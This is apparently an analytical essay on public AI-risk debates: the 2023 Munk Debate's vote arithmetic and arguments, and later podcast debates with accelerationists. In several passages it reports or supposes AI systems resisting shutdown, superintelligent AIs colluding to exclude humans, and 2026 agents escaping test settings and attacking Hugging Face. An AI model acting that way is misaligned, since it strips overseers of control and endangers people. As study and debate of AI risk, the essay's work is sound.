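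A high turnout would not have solved the other problem, which is that the people who answered the email may have differed from those who didn't. Imagine that 670 people voted for the resolution in the hall and 330 against, and that none of them ever changed their minds. If half of the supporters answered the email and 57 percent of the opponents did, the second vote would be 335 to 188, and support would be 64 percent. In general, if opponents are *k* times as likely to answer as supporters, the result matches the official one when

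67 / (67 + 33*k*) = 0.64, which gives *k* ≈ 1.14

So even if nobody had changed their mind, the published result could have appeared if opponents were just 14 percent more likely than supporters to answer. The 61 percent in the video would have required a difference of only about 30 percent. Gaps of this size are plausible. For example, people who thought the underdogs had done well might have been keener to record that opinion.

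The bias could equally have gone the other way, in which case the skeptics did better than the official result indicates. If support had fallen to 60 percent but supporters answered about 19 percent more often than opponents, the emailed vote would again have come out at 64 percent.

Epstein, at the Soho Forum, is more cautious about small margins and regards any win by less than 5 percent as a dead heat. Of the series' first 60 debates, 14 ended that way. By this standard, the Munk result is a dead heat if the margin is the skeptics' 3-point gain, but a narrow win if the margin is the 6-point gap between their gain and the proponents' loss.

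### How many people changed their minds?

Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That confuses net change with gross change. Suppose that the same 1,000 people voted both times and the totals were exactly 67 and 64 percent. All of the following are possible:

| What happened | For to against | Against to for | People who switched |
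|---|---|---|---|
| Only supporters switched | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Each side lost 9 percent of its people | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| As many people as possible switched | 360 | 330 | 690 |

The share of the audience that changed sides could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 69 percent. One reader of von Wendt's post concluded that people had largely not changed their minds, even though 92 percent had said they could, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether that is true. In 2020, a commenter at Econlib had asked debate organizers to publish a grid with the first votes in the rows and the second votes in the columns, which would show how many people switched.

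The middle row of the table also undermines the idea that the skeptics were more persuasive. In that scenario, each side wins over about one in eleven of the other's supporters. The proponents still lose ground because they started with twice as many supporters, so the skeptics would have won officially even if both sides had been equally persuasive.

Evidence from another series suggests this handicap is real. *Intelligence Squared*, the American series now called Open to Debate, recorded how individual audience members moved between "for", "against" and "undecided." *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 of its debates, found seven in which at least 60 percent of the audience supported the resolution at the start. The side arguing for the resolution lost six of those seven. Seven debates are too few to prove much, and the analysis looked for patterns after the fact, but the arithmetic gives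 a reason to expect this pattern.

In the same data, a small net change can hide a lot of movement. At a debate in June 2018 on whether safe spaces are dangerous, support for the resolution fell by 1 point, from 57 to 56 percent. Yet 26 percent of the audience members who had supported it switched to opposing it, and 44 percent of those who had opposed it switched to supporting it. Together they made up about a quarter of the audience. The side arguing for the resolution also won over more of the undecided voters but still lost under the series' rules.

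### Other Munk votes

Unlike the AI debate, the 2022 media debate passes these tests. With 1,000 independent votes in each poll, its 19-point swing would be almost nine standard errors. Uneven voting alone could have produced that swing only if supporters had been more than twice as likely as opponents to take part in the second vote. *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada* (Taibbi, 2022) calls the result the most decisive win in the history of the series, though a 2013 debate on whether men are obsolete had a larger swing, of 28 points.

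Small swings are common, however. Across the 33 Munk Debates from 2008 to November 2026 with a published swing, the median was 6 points, and 12 debates had a smaller swing than the one on AI. The small net swing in the AI debate is therefore no sign that people's minds are unusually hard to change on the subject.

The voting had also gone wrong before. In November 2018 Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, argued against the writer David Frum that the future of Western politics was populist. The screen at the end showed 57 percent for Bannon's side and 43 percent against, but those figures were the answers to a question about being open to changing one's mind. Global News' *Chanting protesters delay Toronto debate involving ex-Trump strategist Steve Bannon* (2018) reported them as the result and later corrected them. The true final vote was 28 to 72, the same as at the start,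 according to Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018). Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that it was the first time the series had used real-time electronic voting instead of paper ballots.

In 2018, 57 percent of the audience said that they might change their minds, and the totals did not move. Before the media debate, 82 percent said so, and the vote swung 19 points. The share was highest before the 2023 AI debate, at 92 percent, but the net movement was only 3 points.

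## The 2023 Munk Debate: which arguments were answered

The skeptics won the Munk vote by 3 points, but they did not agree on why the resolution was wrong. Melanie Mitchell argued that AI capable of threatening humanity was nowhere in sight. Yann LeCun thought that AI as capable as people might come fairly soon, and that engineers would make it safe. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio therefore had two different cases to answer. Von Wendt and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, both side with the proponents, and both wrote up the positions:

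| Speaker | When might AI match or outdo people? | Would it threaten humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Yes, through rogue AI, misuse or people losing out to machines |
| Bengio | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Yes, through misuse or loss of control |
| LeCun | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, but not with language models | No, because people will build it to obey |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | No, because it will stay well below human level for a long time |

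Only one of the skeptics had to be right for their conclusion to hold. If a listener gave Mitchell an 80 percent chance of being right about capability, and LeCun an 80 percent chance of being right about safety if Mitchell was wrong, the remaining risk would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. That is a big reduction, but 4 percent is not "negligible", the word LeCun used on stage. Von Wendt suspected that the skeptics' disagreement helped them anyway, because it made LeCun look like a moderate between Mitchell and the other two debaters.

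### Was superhuman AI near?

Mitchell pointed out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also predicted superintelligent machines, which never arrived. She also doubted that "superintelligence" had a clear meaning. She argued that human intelligence is adapted to human bodies, needs and social life, while an AI system learns only from data people produced. In her interview with Griffiths (2023), she gave the example of babies, who learn how the world works by acting on it. Much of what they learn is not on Wikipedia, so a *language model*, which learns by predicting text, can't learn it there.

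Mitchell thought that reporters also exaggerated what language models did by themselves. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. GPT-4 couldn't reach the web, and Mitchell found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in.

Bengio replied that he had once thought human-level AI was a long way off, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. He argued that the brain is a biological machine and that there is no scientific reason why engineers could not build something as smart. Computers would then have an advantage, since they can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio admitted that current systems were bad at slow, step-by-step reasoning, which he called System 2, a term from psychology. He told Griffiths that researchers might find the missing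 ingredients in a few years or in a few decades. In his closing statement, Tegmark added that scientists have made overconfident predictions in both directions. If so, the failed forecasts Mitchell cited are a reason for uncertainty rather than for expecting a long wait.

Mitchell never said how many years the "foreseeable future" covered, so the debate did not address the crux of her case, which was how sure anyone can be about timing. Her case required high confidence, because if superhuman AI, once built, carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a skeptic who relies on timing alone has to be 99.9 percent confident that nobody will build it within 30 years to keep the total risk over that period below 1 in 10,000.

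Byrnes thinks such confidence is unjustified. He agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but other researchers are working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and AI that learns through a body. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was itself an obscure part of the field. He adds that 30 years is well within the foreseeable future in climate policy, where people routinely plan for 2050 and beyond. Neither proponent seems to have made this reply on stage.

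A later result undercut Mitchell's doubts about reasoning. The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026 did what Bengio had said current systems could not, at the early end of his range. The result is a weaker test of Mitchell's argument about babies, because a proof does not require the everyday physical and social knowledge she had in mind. The proponents also made a bad forecast. No system was better than people at everything by mid-2025, when the two years Tegmark had mentioned were up.

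LeCun made the most precise prediction, betting that *autoregressive* language models, which generate text by predicting each word or part of a word from what came before, would disappear within five years. He expected developers to replace them with systems that could plan and were easier to control. He will probably lose the bet, which runs until June 2028. The leading systems of late 2026 are still language models, although companies now also train them by trial and error to reason and use tools. LeCun kept to his view after the debate. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he later discussed his "dead end" remark about language models with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, while he was still at Meta. He has since left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is working on a different design.

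### Could people keep it docile?

LeCun's bet also matters for safety. He told Griffiths that if scaling up language models did produce human-level intelligence, the resulting systems would be "intrinsically unsafe." He was calm because he expected a better design to replace them, so if he was wrong about that, his own reasoning is a reason to worry.

On stage, LeCun proposed *objective-driven AI*, in which built-in goals and safety limits control what the system does. Engineers could also give it emotions such as empathy. They would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved properly, and only then build a smarter one. He compared this to making turbojets safe, which took decades of hard engineering.

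He also denied that a smart machine would want power. He told Griffiths that baboons and chimpanzees care about dominance because they evolved in hierarchies, while orangutans don't want to dominate anybody. In his view, people could leave that desire out of a machine. On stage, the skeptics compared the task to writing laws, which align people's private aims with the common good.

Bengio warned the audience about machines that try to preserve themselves. His reason, as he had told Griffiths, was in effect instrumental convergence, which would give even an AI modeled on an orangutan a reason to resist being switched off. This argument directly answered LeCun's point about dominance.

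Tegmark attacked the step-by-step method instead. He argued that the "blast radius" of technology has grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, and that trial and error worked for weaker technologies because people survived the errors. They might not survive a mistake with superhuman AI. *Munk Debate on AI*, a LessWrong post from 2025, quotes Bengio as saying that LeCun kept proposing solutions, "which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

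This exchange came closer to a crux than any other. LeCun's confidence depended on his design, but he had told Griffiths that nobody had built it, "So we don't know if it works." The proponents apparently never got him to repeat this in front of the audience. Byrnes considers the design the biggest source of his own disagreement with LeCun. He thinks it would produce AI that pursues its own interests with callous disregard for people, and that LeCun would drop many of his other arguments if he agreed. *Munk Debate on AI* is less critical of LeCun and argues that building and testing in small steps is not reckless.

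Developing AI in small steps is safe only if each step can be tested safely. LeCun told Griffiths that early systems would sit in a "sandbox", a closed environment where people could switch them off. By 2026 AI agents had broken out of test settings and attacked outside computers. LeCun could reply that people survived these failures and can learn from them, as his method requires, but his argument assumed that early systems would be easy to contain.

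He also told Griffiths that people won't want dangerous machines, so nobody has an incentive to build them unless they mean harm. His example was the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers planned in the 1950s and gave up because they were too dangerous. The proponents mentioned tobacco companies, which had also said that their products were safe. David Krueger, commenting on von Wendt's post, supplied the economic argument missing from the stage debate. Safety from extinction is a common good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so companies can be expected to provide too little of it.

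Mitchell expected good behavior for a different reason. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in all respects but lacks common sense. She argued that a superintelligence asked to fix climate change would know that the person asking didn't want human extinction. The proponents replied that getting a computer to do what people intend is an open problem. That is true, but Mitchell could reply that a superintelligence would be clever enough to work out what people meant.

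A commenter on von Wendt's post gave the better answer, that an AI could understand what people want and not care. Byrnes illustrates this with high-functioning sociopaths, who know that others think it wrong to murder a friend and take his things but are not moved by it. The proponents made most of this argument elsewhere in the discussion, when they said that intelligence is a tool for good or ill and that a smarter Hitler would have done more damage. They don't seem to have used it against Mitchell's argument about common sense, so the assumption her argument depends on went untested. GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's question about curing cancer supports her on whether a system would understand what people want, but not on whether it would care.

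In Tegmark's scenario, people voluntarily hand over control to AI to keep up with their competitors, which could happen even if the AI were perfectly docile. The skeptics answered that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency, and that AI might not make companies more competitive. The proponents had a good reply to the first point. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but superhuman AI would be better than people at both. The second point depended on AI's capabilities, which the speakers had already failed to agree on.

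In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to avoid the problem of machines with their own aims by building AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

### Would defenders with better AI win?

LeCun replied to Bengio's worry about misuse that the good people would have better AI. His main example was social media, where companies already used AI to remove hate speech and propaganda, and AI was automatically removing a much larger share of harmful content than before. He accepted that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think they always would. Mitchell added that terrorists could already find out online how to make weapons, and that society's complexity protects it from sudden shocks.

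Tegmark emphasized intent. Some people commit mass shootings because they want to kill as many others as possible, and an obedient superintelligence would help them do it. He could have strengthened this with some arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 groups attempt a catastrophic attack and that defenders stop each one with a probability of 99.9 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

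A social network that misses one hateful post in a thousand is doing very well, but a defense against engineered plagues needs a far better record. The number of attempts in this example is invented, and Mitchell would say that almost none of them could succeed. Even so, the example shows why content moderation is a poor model for a risk in which a single failure could be fatal.

LeCun's support for open-source AI also weakened his position. He wanted future systems to be like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing and checking. But if laboratories publish their best models, attackers can use them too. Defenders would still have more people, money and computing power, but not a better model. Bengio raised the misuse of open-source AI, but the speakers seem not to have discussed how openness would affect the defenders' lead.

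Byrnes makes the more basic objection that good people can't rely on powerful AI to protect them if nobody knows how to build powerful AI that does what they want. Krueger wrote that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had acknowledged failing to prevent its role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and faced a $150 billion lawsuit. This is a telling reply to an argument based on content moderation, because the company had the means to act and did not use them well enough.

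The speakers exchanged general impressions but never addressed the central question of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. To answer it, they would probably have needed to discuss propaganda, hacking and biological weapons separately. The 2026 hacking of Hugging Face suggests that treating the problem as a contest between good and bad people is incomplete, because the attackers were AI agents. It does not settle the question, since LeCun had badly funded human criminals in mind.

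### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk takes attention from real problems, such as misinformation and bias. She thought Geoffrey Hinton had played these down in favor of the idea that AI would take over. She also argued that speculation could keep people from getting the benefits of AI in science, medicine and education, much as unfounded fears about vaccines lead to calls for restrictions.

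Bengio gave the best reply on stage when he said that people can take the harms of current AI seriously and still prepare for worse ones. He also thought that admitting the larger danger would speed up safety research. A commenter on von Wendt's post wished someone had asked whether nuclear weapons were a science-fiction risk in the 1930s.

None of this could settle a resolution of fact, and Byrnes points out that Mitchell's argument assumes the resolution is false. If AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believes, the subject deserves attention even if other serious problems get less, but it deserves none if the chance is negligible. He also thinks the same logic would make any problem a distraction from another, such as climate change from obesity.

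As one of his readers objected, that last point overlooks trade-offs. A government that spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars would be neglecting better uses for the money. Byrnes agreed that such trade-offs exist but did not think Mitchell was trying to compare causes. She could have made a stronger case by naming something that governments or researchers had stopped doing because of worries about extinction.

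Events since then have given her argument little support. Unease about jobs and data centers seems to have helped Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, so in that case the two kinds of concern reinforced each other.

### Who had to prove what?

Much of the debate rested on a disagreement about what to assume when the evidence is poor. Mitchell wanted claims about AI's dangers to be based on scientific evidence, and said there was none for an existential threat. Tegmark tried to reverse the burden of proof by noting that two thirds of the audience already saw a threat and asking the skeptics for extraordinary evidence that there wasn't one. This was a weak argument, since the audience's first vote was not evidence of how dangerous AI was.

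Bengio gave a better answer to LeCun's claim that the disaster scenarios were impossible to disprove. He took up a comparison with a teapot floating in space, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody has reason to believe. Bengio replied that there is no evidence for the teapot, but plenty that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

Tegmark repeatedly asked the skeptics for probabilities. They accepted that the risk was not zero, but LeCun offered only his asteroid comparison and Mitchell refused to give a number. Mitchell had a reasonable excuse, because any figure for an unprecedented event is partly a guess. But calling a risk too small to worry about implies a rough estimate, and listeners needed to know how rough it was.

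LeCun's comparison was hard to reconcile with his own views. If Tegmark's figure of 1 in 100 million is the chance of a fatal asteroid in any one year, the chance over 20 years is about 1 in 5 million. Suppose LeCun gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving in that time. For the total risk from AI to be equally small, the chance of disaster once it arrived could be no more than

(1 / 5,000,000) ÷ 0.5 = 1 in 2.5 million

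He would need that much confidence in a design nobody had built. Turbojets became extremely reliable only after many failures that engineers could study. Nobody on stage seems to have challenged him on this.

Byrnes answers Mitchell's demand for evidence with an analogy. Suppose astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer to Earth every year. No tested mathematical model could estimate how likely the aliens are to wipe people out, yet it would be foolish to call the risk negligible. The analogy works as a reply to anyone who insists on such a model. It is less useful for estimating the risk from AI, because everyone in the story can see the ships, whereas Mitchell doubted that superintelligence was coming.

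The speakers exposed this disagreement about the burden of proof but did not agree on a standard. A good way to look for one is to ask what observation would change someone's mind. Before the debate, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about why Hinton had changed his mind and why he disagreed with Hinton, but he never named an observation.

The evidence Mitchell asked for is still incomplete, even according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. But AI systems have improved much faster than she expected, so the argument about where they are heading is stronger than it was in 2023. LeCun's view has changed little, as his place at the bottom of Axios' list suggests.

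At the Munk Debate, Tegmark argued that companies should have to prove advanced AI safe before releasing it, as drug makers do with medicines. *Town Hall*, Digital Watch's account of a panel on AI ethics, reports that he made the same case for binding safety standards. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* reports that by November 2025 he was arguing for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. His opponent, Ball, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

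### How the sides talked past each other

Byrnes published a list of five confusions a few days after the debate:

1. The speakers disagreed over whether to count future safety work. LeCun saw no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to recognize the risk so that they would solve it.
2. They argued about how soon dangerous AI might come and whether language models would lead to it, although the resolution mentioned neither.
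3. Both sides used arguments partly to create a favorable impression of their own camp.
4. They moved from whether the risk existed to what governments should do about it.
5. They moved from whether it existed to whether other problems mattered more.

To explain the first confusion, Byrnes compares AI to fire. Fires rarely spread through modern cities because fire departments stop them. An outsider might therefore say that fire isn't a serious threat, while the fire chief has to treat it as one. Similarly, LeCun and Bengio could have agreed about the danger of badly designed AI and still voted differently. Byrnes does not think this was a major source of confusion, but it accounts for much of the exchange about LeCun's proposed solutions.

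Byrnes blames his own side for part of the second, because Bengio came close to implying that people should worry only if superhuman AI might arrive within 20 years. Byrnes writes that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Timing was still relevant to Mitchell's argument, since superhuman AI may never exist, while the meteor would already be on a known course.

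The fourth confusion may have lost the proponents votes. The moderator introduced Tegmark as having called for a moratorium, so a listener who disliked that idea had a reason to vote against the resolution even while accepting the risk. Byrnes, for example, considers the risk very large but was weakly against a proposed ban on training large models. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests openly debating a policy instead, such as whether researchers should slow down or whether they should publish their most advanced models. LeCun's views on safety and open-source AI would have been directly relevant to either resolution.

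### How each camp heard the debate

Von Wendt thought that the proponents had much better arguments but presented them badly. In his view, Bengio and Tegmark drew on two decades of research, while their opponents relied on rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology. These were persuasive because they are familiar to everyone. He recommended that proponents explain orthogonality and instrumental goals at the start, then return to them whenever a skeptic claimed that a superintelligence would have no reason to do harm. He also suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, so that Bengio would look moderate.

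Tim Scarfe and David Foster judged the debate quite differently on MLST, a machine-learning podcast. They criticized Tegmark for describing enormous harm without a credible account of how AI would cause it. They thought Bengio had no evidence that machines would develop a desire to preserve themselves, and they strongly agreed with Mitchell that such scenarios were speculation. They shared LeCun's conclusion but criticized him for being too broad and giving too few details about why nobody should fear superintelligence.

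Scarfe and Foster were right that the proponents needed a more detailed mechanism, and their complaint about LeCun was fair, since he asked people to trust a design he barely described. But they also complained that no speaker had shown that "today's AI" was an existential threat. Bengio had never claimed it was, and tests of GPT-4 could provide only indirect evidence about the future systems that worried him.

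Each of these verdicts matched what the critic already believed, and von Wendt admitted that he was heavily biased. One commenter on his post, however, moved toward Bengio's view despite thinking that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and regretting that the organizers had invited Tegmark. The skeptics had only said things this commenter already knew and agreed with.

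## Podcast debates with accelerationists, 2023 to 2024

Three podcast debates over the year and a half after the Munk debate each had two speakers and no resolution or vote. They lasted between 90 minutes and more than four hours, while the four Munk debaters had shared about 40 minutes of open discussion. Yudkowsky debated the programmer George Hotz in August 2023 and the physicist Stephen Wolfram in November 2024. In February 2024, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes online as "Beff Jezos".

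Verdon founded *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement whose members want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Hotz also wanted faster progress, and he wanted AI to be published openly. Wolfram, who is not an accelerationist, accepted that AI might be risky but doubted that it would develop the kind of goals Yudkowsky feared.

Dwarkesh Podcast's recording of the Hotz debate, *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), had about 202,000 views by June 2026. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* had about 108,000 by May 2025. A view can last a few seconds, and nobody knows how many viewers changed their minds. Most written reactions come from LessWrong, where many readers already shared Yudkowsky's worries.

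### Hotz: would rival AIs unite against people?

Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, debated Yudkowsky live on Twitter and YouTube for 90 minutes. Dwarkesh Patel moderated and promised to rarely intervene, so Hotz chose most of the topics.

Hotz accepted more of the case for existential risk than the Munk skeptics had. He agreed that AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he thought it an extraordinary claim that an AI in a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with microscopic robots. Yudkowsky replied that the danger required only a large enough gap between AI and people, however long it took to develop. He had argued for a sudden takeoff in 2011 and still thought one possible, but his case no longer depended on it.

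Hotz kept returning to how fast AI would advance. He wanted to know when people should shut it down, and he thought slow progress would give researchers time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at that, because he had seen the people working on the problem and did not expect them to solve it. He also thought it was much easier to predict where AI was heading than when it would get there. Hotz did not expect superintelligence within ten years, but he accepted that AI might surpass people at every task in that time, including designing AI. That was a big concession, because such an AI could start an intelligence explosion.

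George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky lost a lot of time disputing whether they had agreed there would be no foom. Hotz repeatedly said they had, and Yudkowsky repeatedly answered that he had not agreed and didn't consider it a crux. One viewer's post, *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, faults both men. Hotz was right that timing matters, but he treated not knowing the date as a reason to think it was decades away, and they passed over the question of foom itself too quickly. Timing can matter without being a crux for Yudkowsky, because a government deciding what to do this year needs some idea of the date even if the outcome would be the same in 10 years or 50.

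They also argued about whether minds far beyond ours are physically possible. The *Landauer limit* is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about a million times more than this, while Hotz thought it was close to the limit. Hotz's own figures favor Yudkowsky. He put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts. If each operation erases one bit at body temperature, the minimum is

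10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 0.00003 watts

which is almost 700,000 times less than the brain uses. Operations that erase 100 bits each would still leave a factor of nearly 7,000.

The most original part of the debate was about what would happen if there were many superintelligent AIs. Yudkowsky compared people to planets, AIs that could help them to moons, and other AIs to suns, and argued that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz replied that humans fight wars against each other, and asked why a future war should be humans against machines. He said he would have other people and their AIs on his side, and that a hostile AI would find it easier to take apart Jupiter than him. In another debate, against Leahy, he concluded that spreading AI widely would stop any one system from dominating.

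Yudkowsky answered that very intelligent AIs would rather bargain than fight. Suppose two evenly matched AIs both want resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 40 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so war is worth 30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30, such as an equal split of 50 each. Now suppose that people own resources worth 20 and can do damage worth only 1 if the AIs seize them. The two AIs together gain 19 by seizing them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how AIs could have conflicting goals, dislike each other's plans and still have a common interest in leaving people out.

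Hotz's best hope was that some powerful AIs would side with humans. But he also said that alignment was probably unsolvable, so it is unclear why "his" AI would stay loyal. He could reply that an AI might defend people in return for something, as a mercenary does, but such an AI could switch sides if someone offered it more.

According to *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, Hotz preferred to argue that the AIs could never trust each other, which he called the whole crux. His example was the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each. Hotz thought provable cooperation in this game was impossible, so AIs would betray each other forever. Yudkowsky said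 only that superintelligent AIs would badly want a solution and be clever enough to find one.

He could have given a stronger reply. Commenters on the summary cited research on a version of the game in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two programs each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will cooperate, even though each program's decision depends on the other's. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate."

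1. If there is a proof of P, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program then cooperates, so P is true.
3. The programs can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. So P is provable, and both programs cooperate.

A program that always defects can't exploit programs that cooperate only when they can prove their opponent will, because they will find no such proof. Hotz was therefore wrong that provable cooperation is impossible in principle. In practice, an AI would also have to know that its rival was really running the code that the AI had been shown, and one commenter doubted that anyone could solve this problem. Another recalled that a program making random moves had won a 2013 tournament despite attempts to enter proof-seeking programs. But AIs may not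 need proofs, since people cooperate with imperfect trust by watching each other and punishing cheats.

Patel asked why any of this would save humanity even if Hotz was right. Hotz imagined superintelligences fighting each other over resources forever and seemed content with that. When Patel asked why an AI that had finished with the other planets wouldn't then come for people, Hotz said that this would be slow and a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that with exponential growth, an AI that used a thousandth of the solar system's resources and doubled its use every year would need all of them in ten years. Hotz's crux was a poor defense against extinction, since a war between AIs could easily kill people even if none of the AIs were hostile to them.

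Hotz was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about aliens. He suggested that their arrival would mean "we're dead", and Yudkowsky replied that unknown aliens had about a 5 percent chance of being nice. Hotz agreed that people would be in trouble against minds billions of times smarter, so his optimism depended on AI not reaching that level for a long time. He feared instead that AI would give people everything they wanted. In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*), he had said humanity might end by amusing itself to death.

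Yudkowsky made smaller concessions, granting that a virus would be unlikely to kill literally everyone and that his proposed international authority over AI chips sounded terrifying.

One commenter on the summary came away agreeing with Hotz and now expected human-level AI in nearly ten years rather than one to three. Another agreed with Hotz overall but thought Yudkowsky was right about the Landauer limit. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, enjoyed the debate but thought 90 percent of such discussions was unproductive, because the speakers start a new disagreement before settling the last one.

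Proponents have since paid more attention to a world with many AIs. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with a world with one dominant AI and found serious risks in both. The attack on Hugging Face that year is some evidence for Yudkowsky, because hundreds of agents worked together without permission. But they all came from OpenAI, so the attack is weaker evidence about AIs with different makers and conflicting goals.

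### Verdon: growth, decentralized power and hypotheticals

Verdon's case for speed began with the harm caused by stagnation. In the March transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), another speaker argues that society's main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation rather than too much change. The speaker says this deprives people of the welfare that growth would have brought and turns politics into a fight over shares of a fixed total. Asked if this was e/acc, Verdon answered, "Nailed it." Nine days later, in *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he said one reason he started the movement was that fear of AI had left some people depressed or suicidal.

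He also wanted power over AI to stay decentralized. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he warned against too much legislation and central control. He argued that if many people and companies have strong AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest, but a regulator that decides who may build it becomes a danger itself. His argument resembles Hotz's but is mainly about people. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the real dividing line was whether someone believes markets tend to align AI with human interests on their own.

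Leahy's approach was to look for exceptions. He asked whether society should ban any technology at all, then raised a series of cases, most of them imaginary. The chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) gives the times:

| Topic | Starts at |
|---|---|
| Should any technology be banned? | 0:05 |
| Leaded gasoline | 0:20 |
| A method for false vacuum collapse | 0:28 |
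| Dangerous aliens | 0:34 |
| Growth or value | 0:39 |
| AI | 1:02 |
| Open-source F-16 designs | 1:11 |
| What Leahy would do | 1:43 |
| Institutions and regulation | 1:50 |

*False vacuum collapse* is a possibility in physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if any part of it dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If somebody found out how to trigger it, publishing the method would be suicidal. Anyone who admits this can no longer argue that more technology is always better, and has to say which technologies are too dangerous and whether AI is one of them.

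The example of the F-16, an American fighter jet, was closer to open-source AI. Leahy argued that if it would be wrong to publish the plans of a weapon, then it may be wrong to publish a powerful AI model. The comparison is imperfect in both directions. Someone who downloads the plans of a jet still needs factories, engines and pilots, but a published AI model is a finished product that runs on ordinary data-center hardware. On the other hand, a fighter jet is built for war, while most uses of AI are peaceful, so keeping a model secret sacrifices far more benefits.

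The two men quarreled over whether this was a fair way to argue. Both often complained of "bait and switch", and Verdon later accused Leahy of grandstanding. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a long set of notes from the proponents' side, concedes that some of Leahy's questions were close to gotchas but considers their purpose clear. It accuses Verdon of a bait and switch in which he would make a modest claim, move to a much stronger one, and then return to the first.

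A hypothetical is a fair test of a general rule, because a rule with no exceptions should hold in strange cases too. But Leahy's vacuum example is poor evidence about AI, because it assumes that everyone knows the technology is deadly, and whether that is true of AI was the point in dispute. Leaded gasoline was a better example because it was a real technology that damaged children's brains for decades, and it took governments to get rid of it. An accelerationist who relies on markets needs to explain why they failed in that case, but could answer that the damage was limited and people eventually corrected it.

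The most revealing subject was whether growth is good in itself or only for what it brings. Suppose that faster technology raised annual growth from 2 to 3 percent for a century. The world would end up richer by a factor of

1.03¹⁰⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.65

Someone who cared only about expected wealth at the end of the century should then accept up to a 62 percent chance of extinction at the start in return for the faster growth, since 1 − 1/2.65 ≈ 0.62. Hardly anyone would take that bet. Verdon briefly admitted at least once that he also valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake, so he could no longer settle a question about AI by pointing to growth alone.

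He and Leahy spent almost an hour, more than a third of the debate, on all this before they turned to AI. The moderator hardly intervened. For about the first two hours they mostly examined Verdon's views, and Leahy had to explain his own plans only later. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* finds that Verdon then asked excellent questions, many of which had no good answers. Leahy's position requires institutions strong enough to stop AI development, but Verdon thought strong institutions were a large part of the danger. This looks more like a crux than anything in the first hour, because people who don't trust governments with that power may reject Leahy's remedy even if they accept that AI could kill everyone.

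Both men said afterwards that it had been a good discussion, but Verdon then accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. The transcript does not support this. Leahy had argued that society limits competition and that the state ultimately enforces those limits by force, and in the studio Verdon had noted the awkward wording without much concern.

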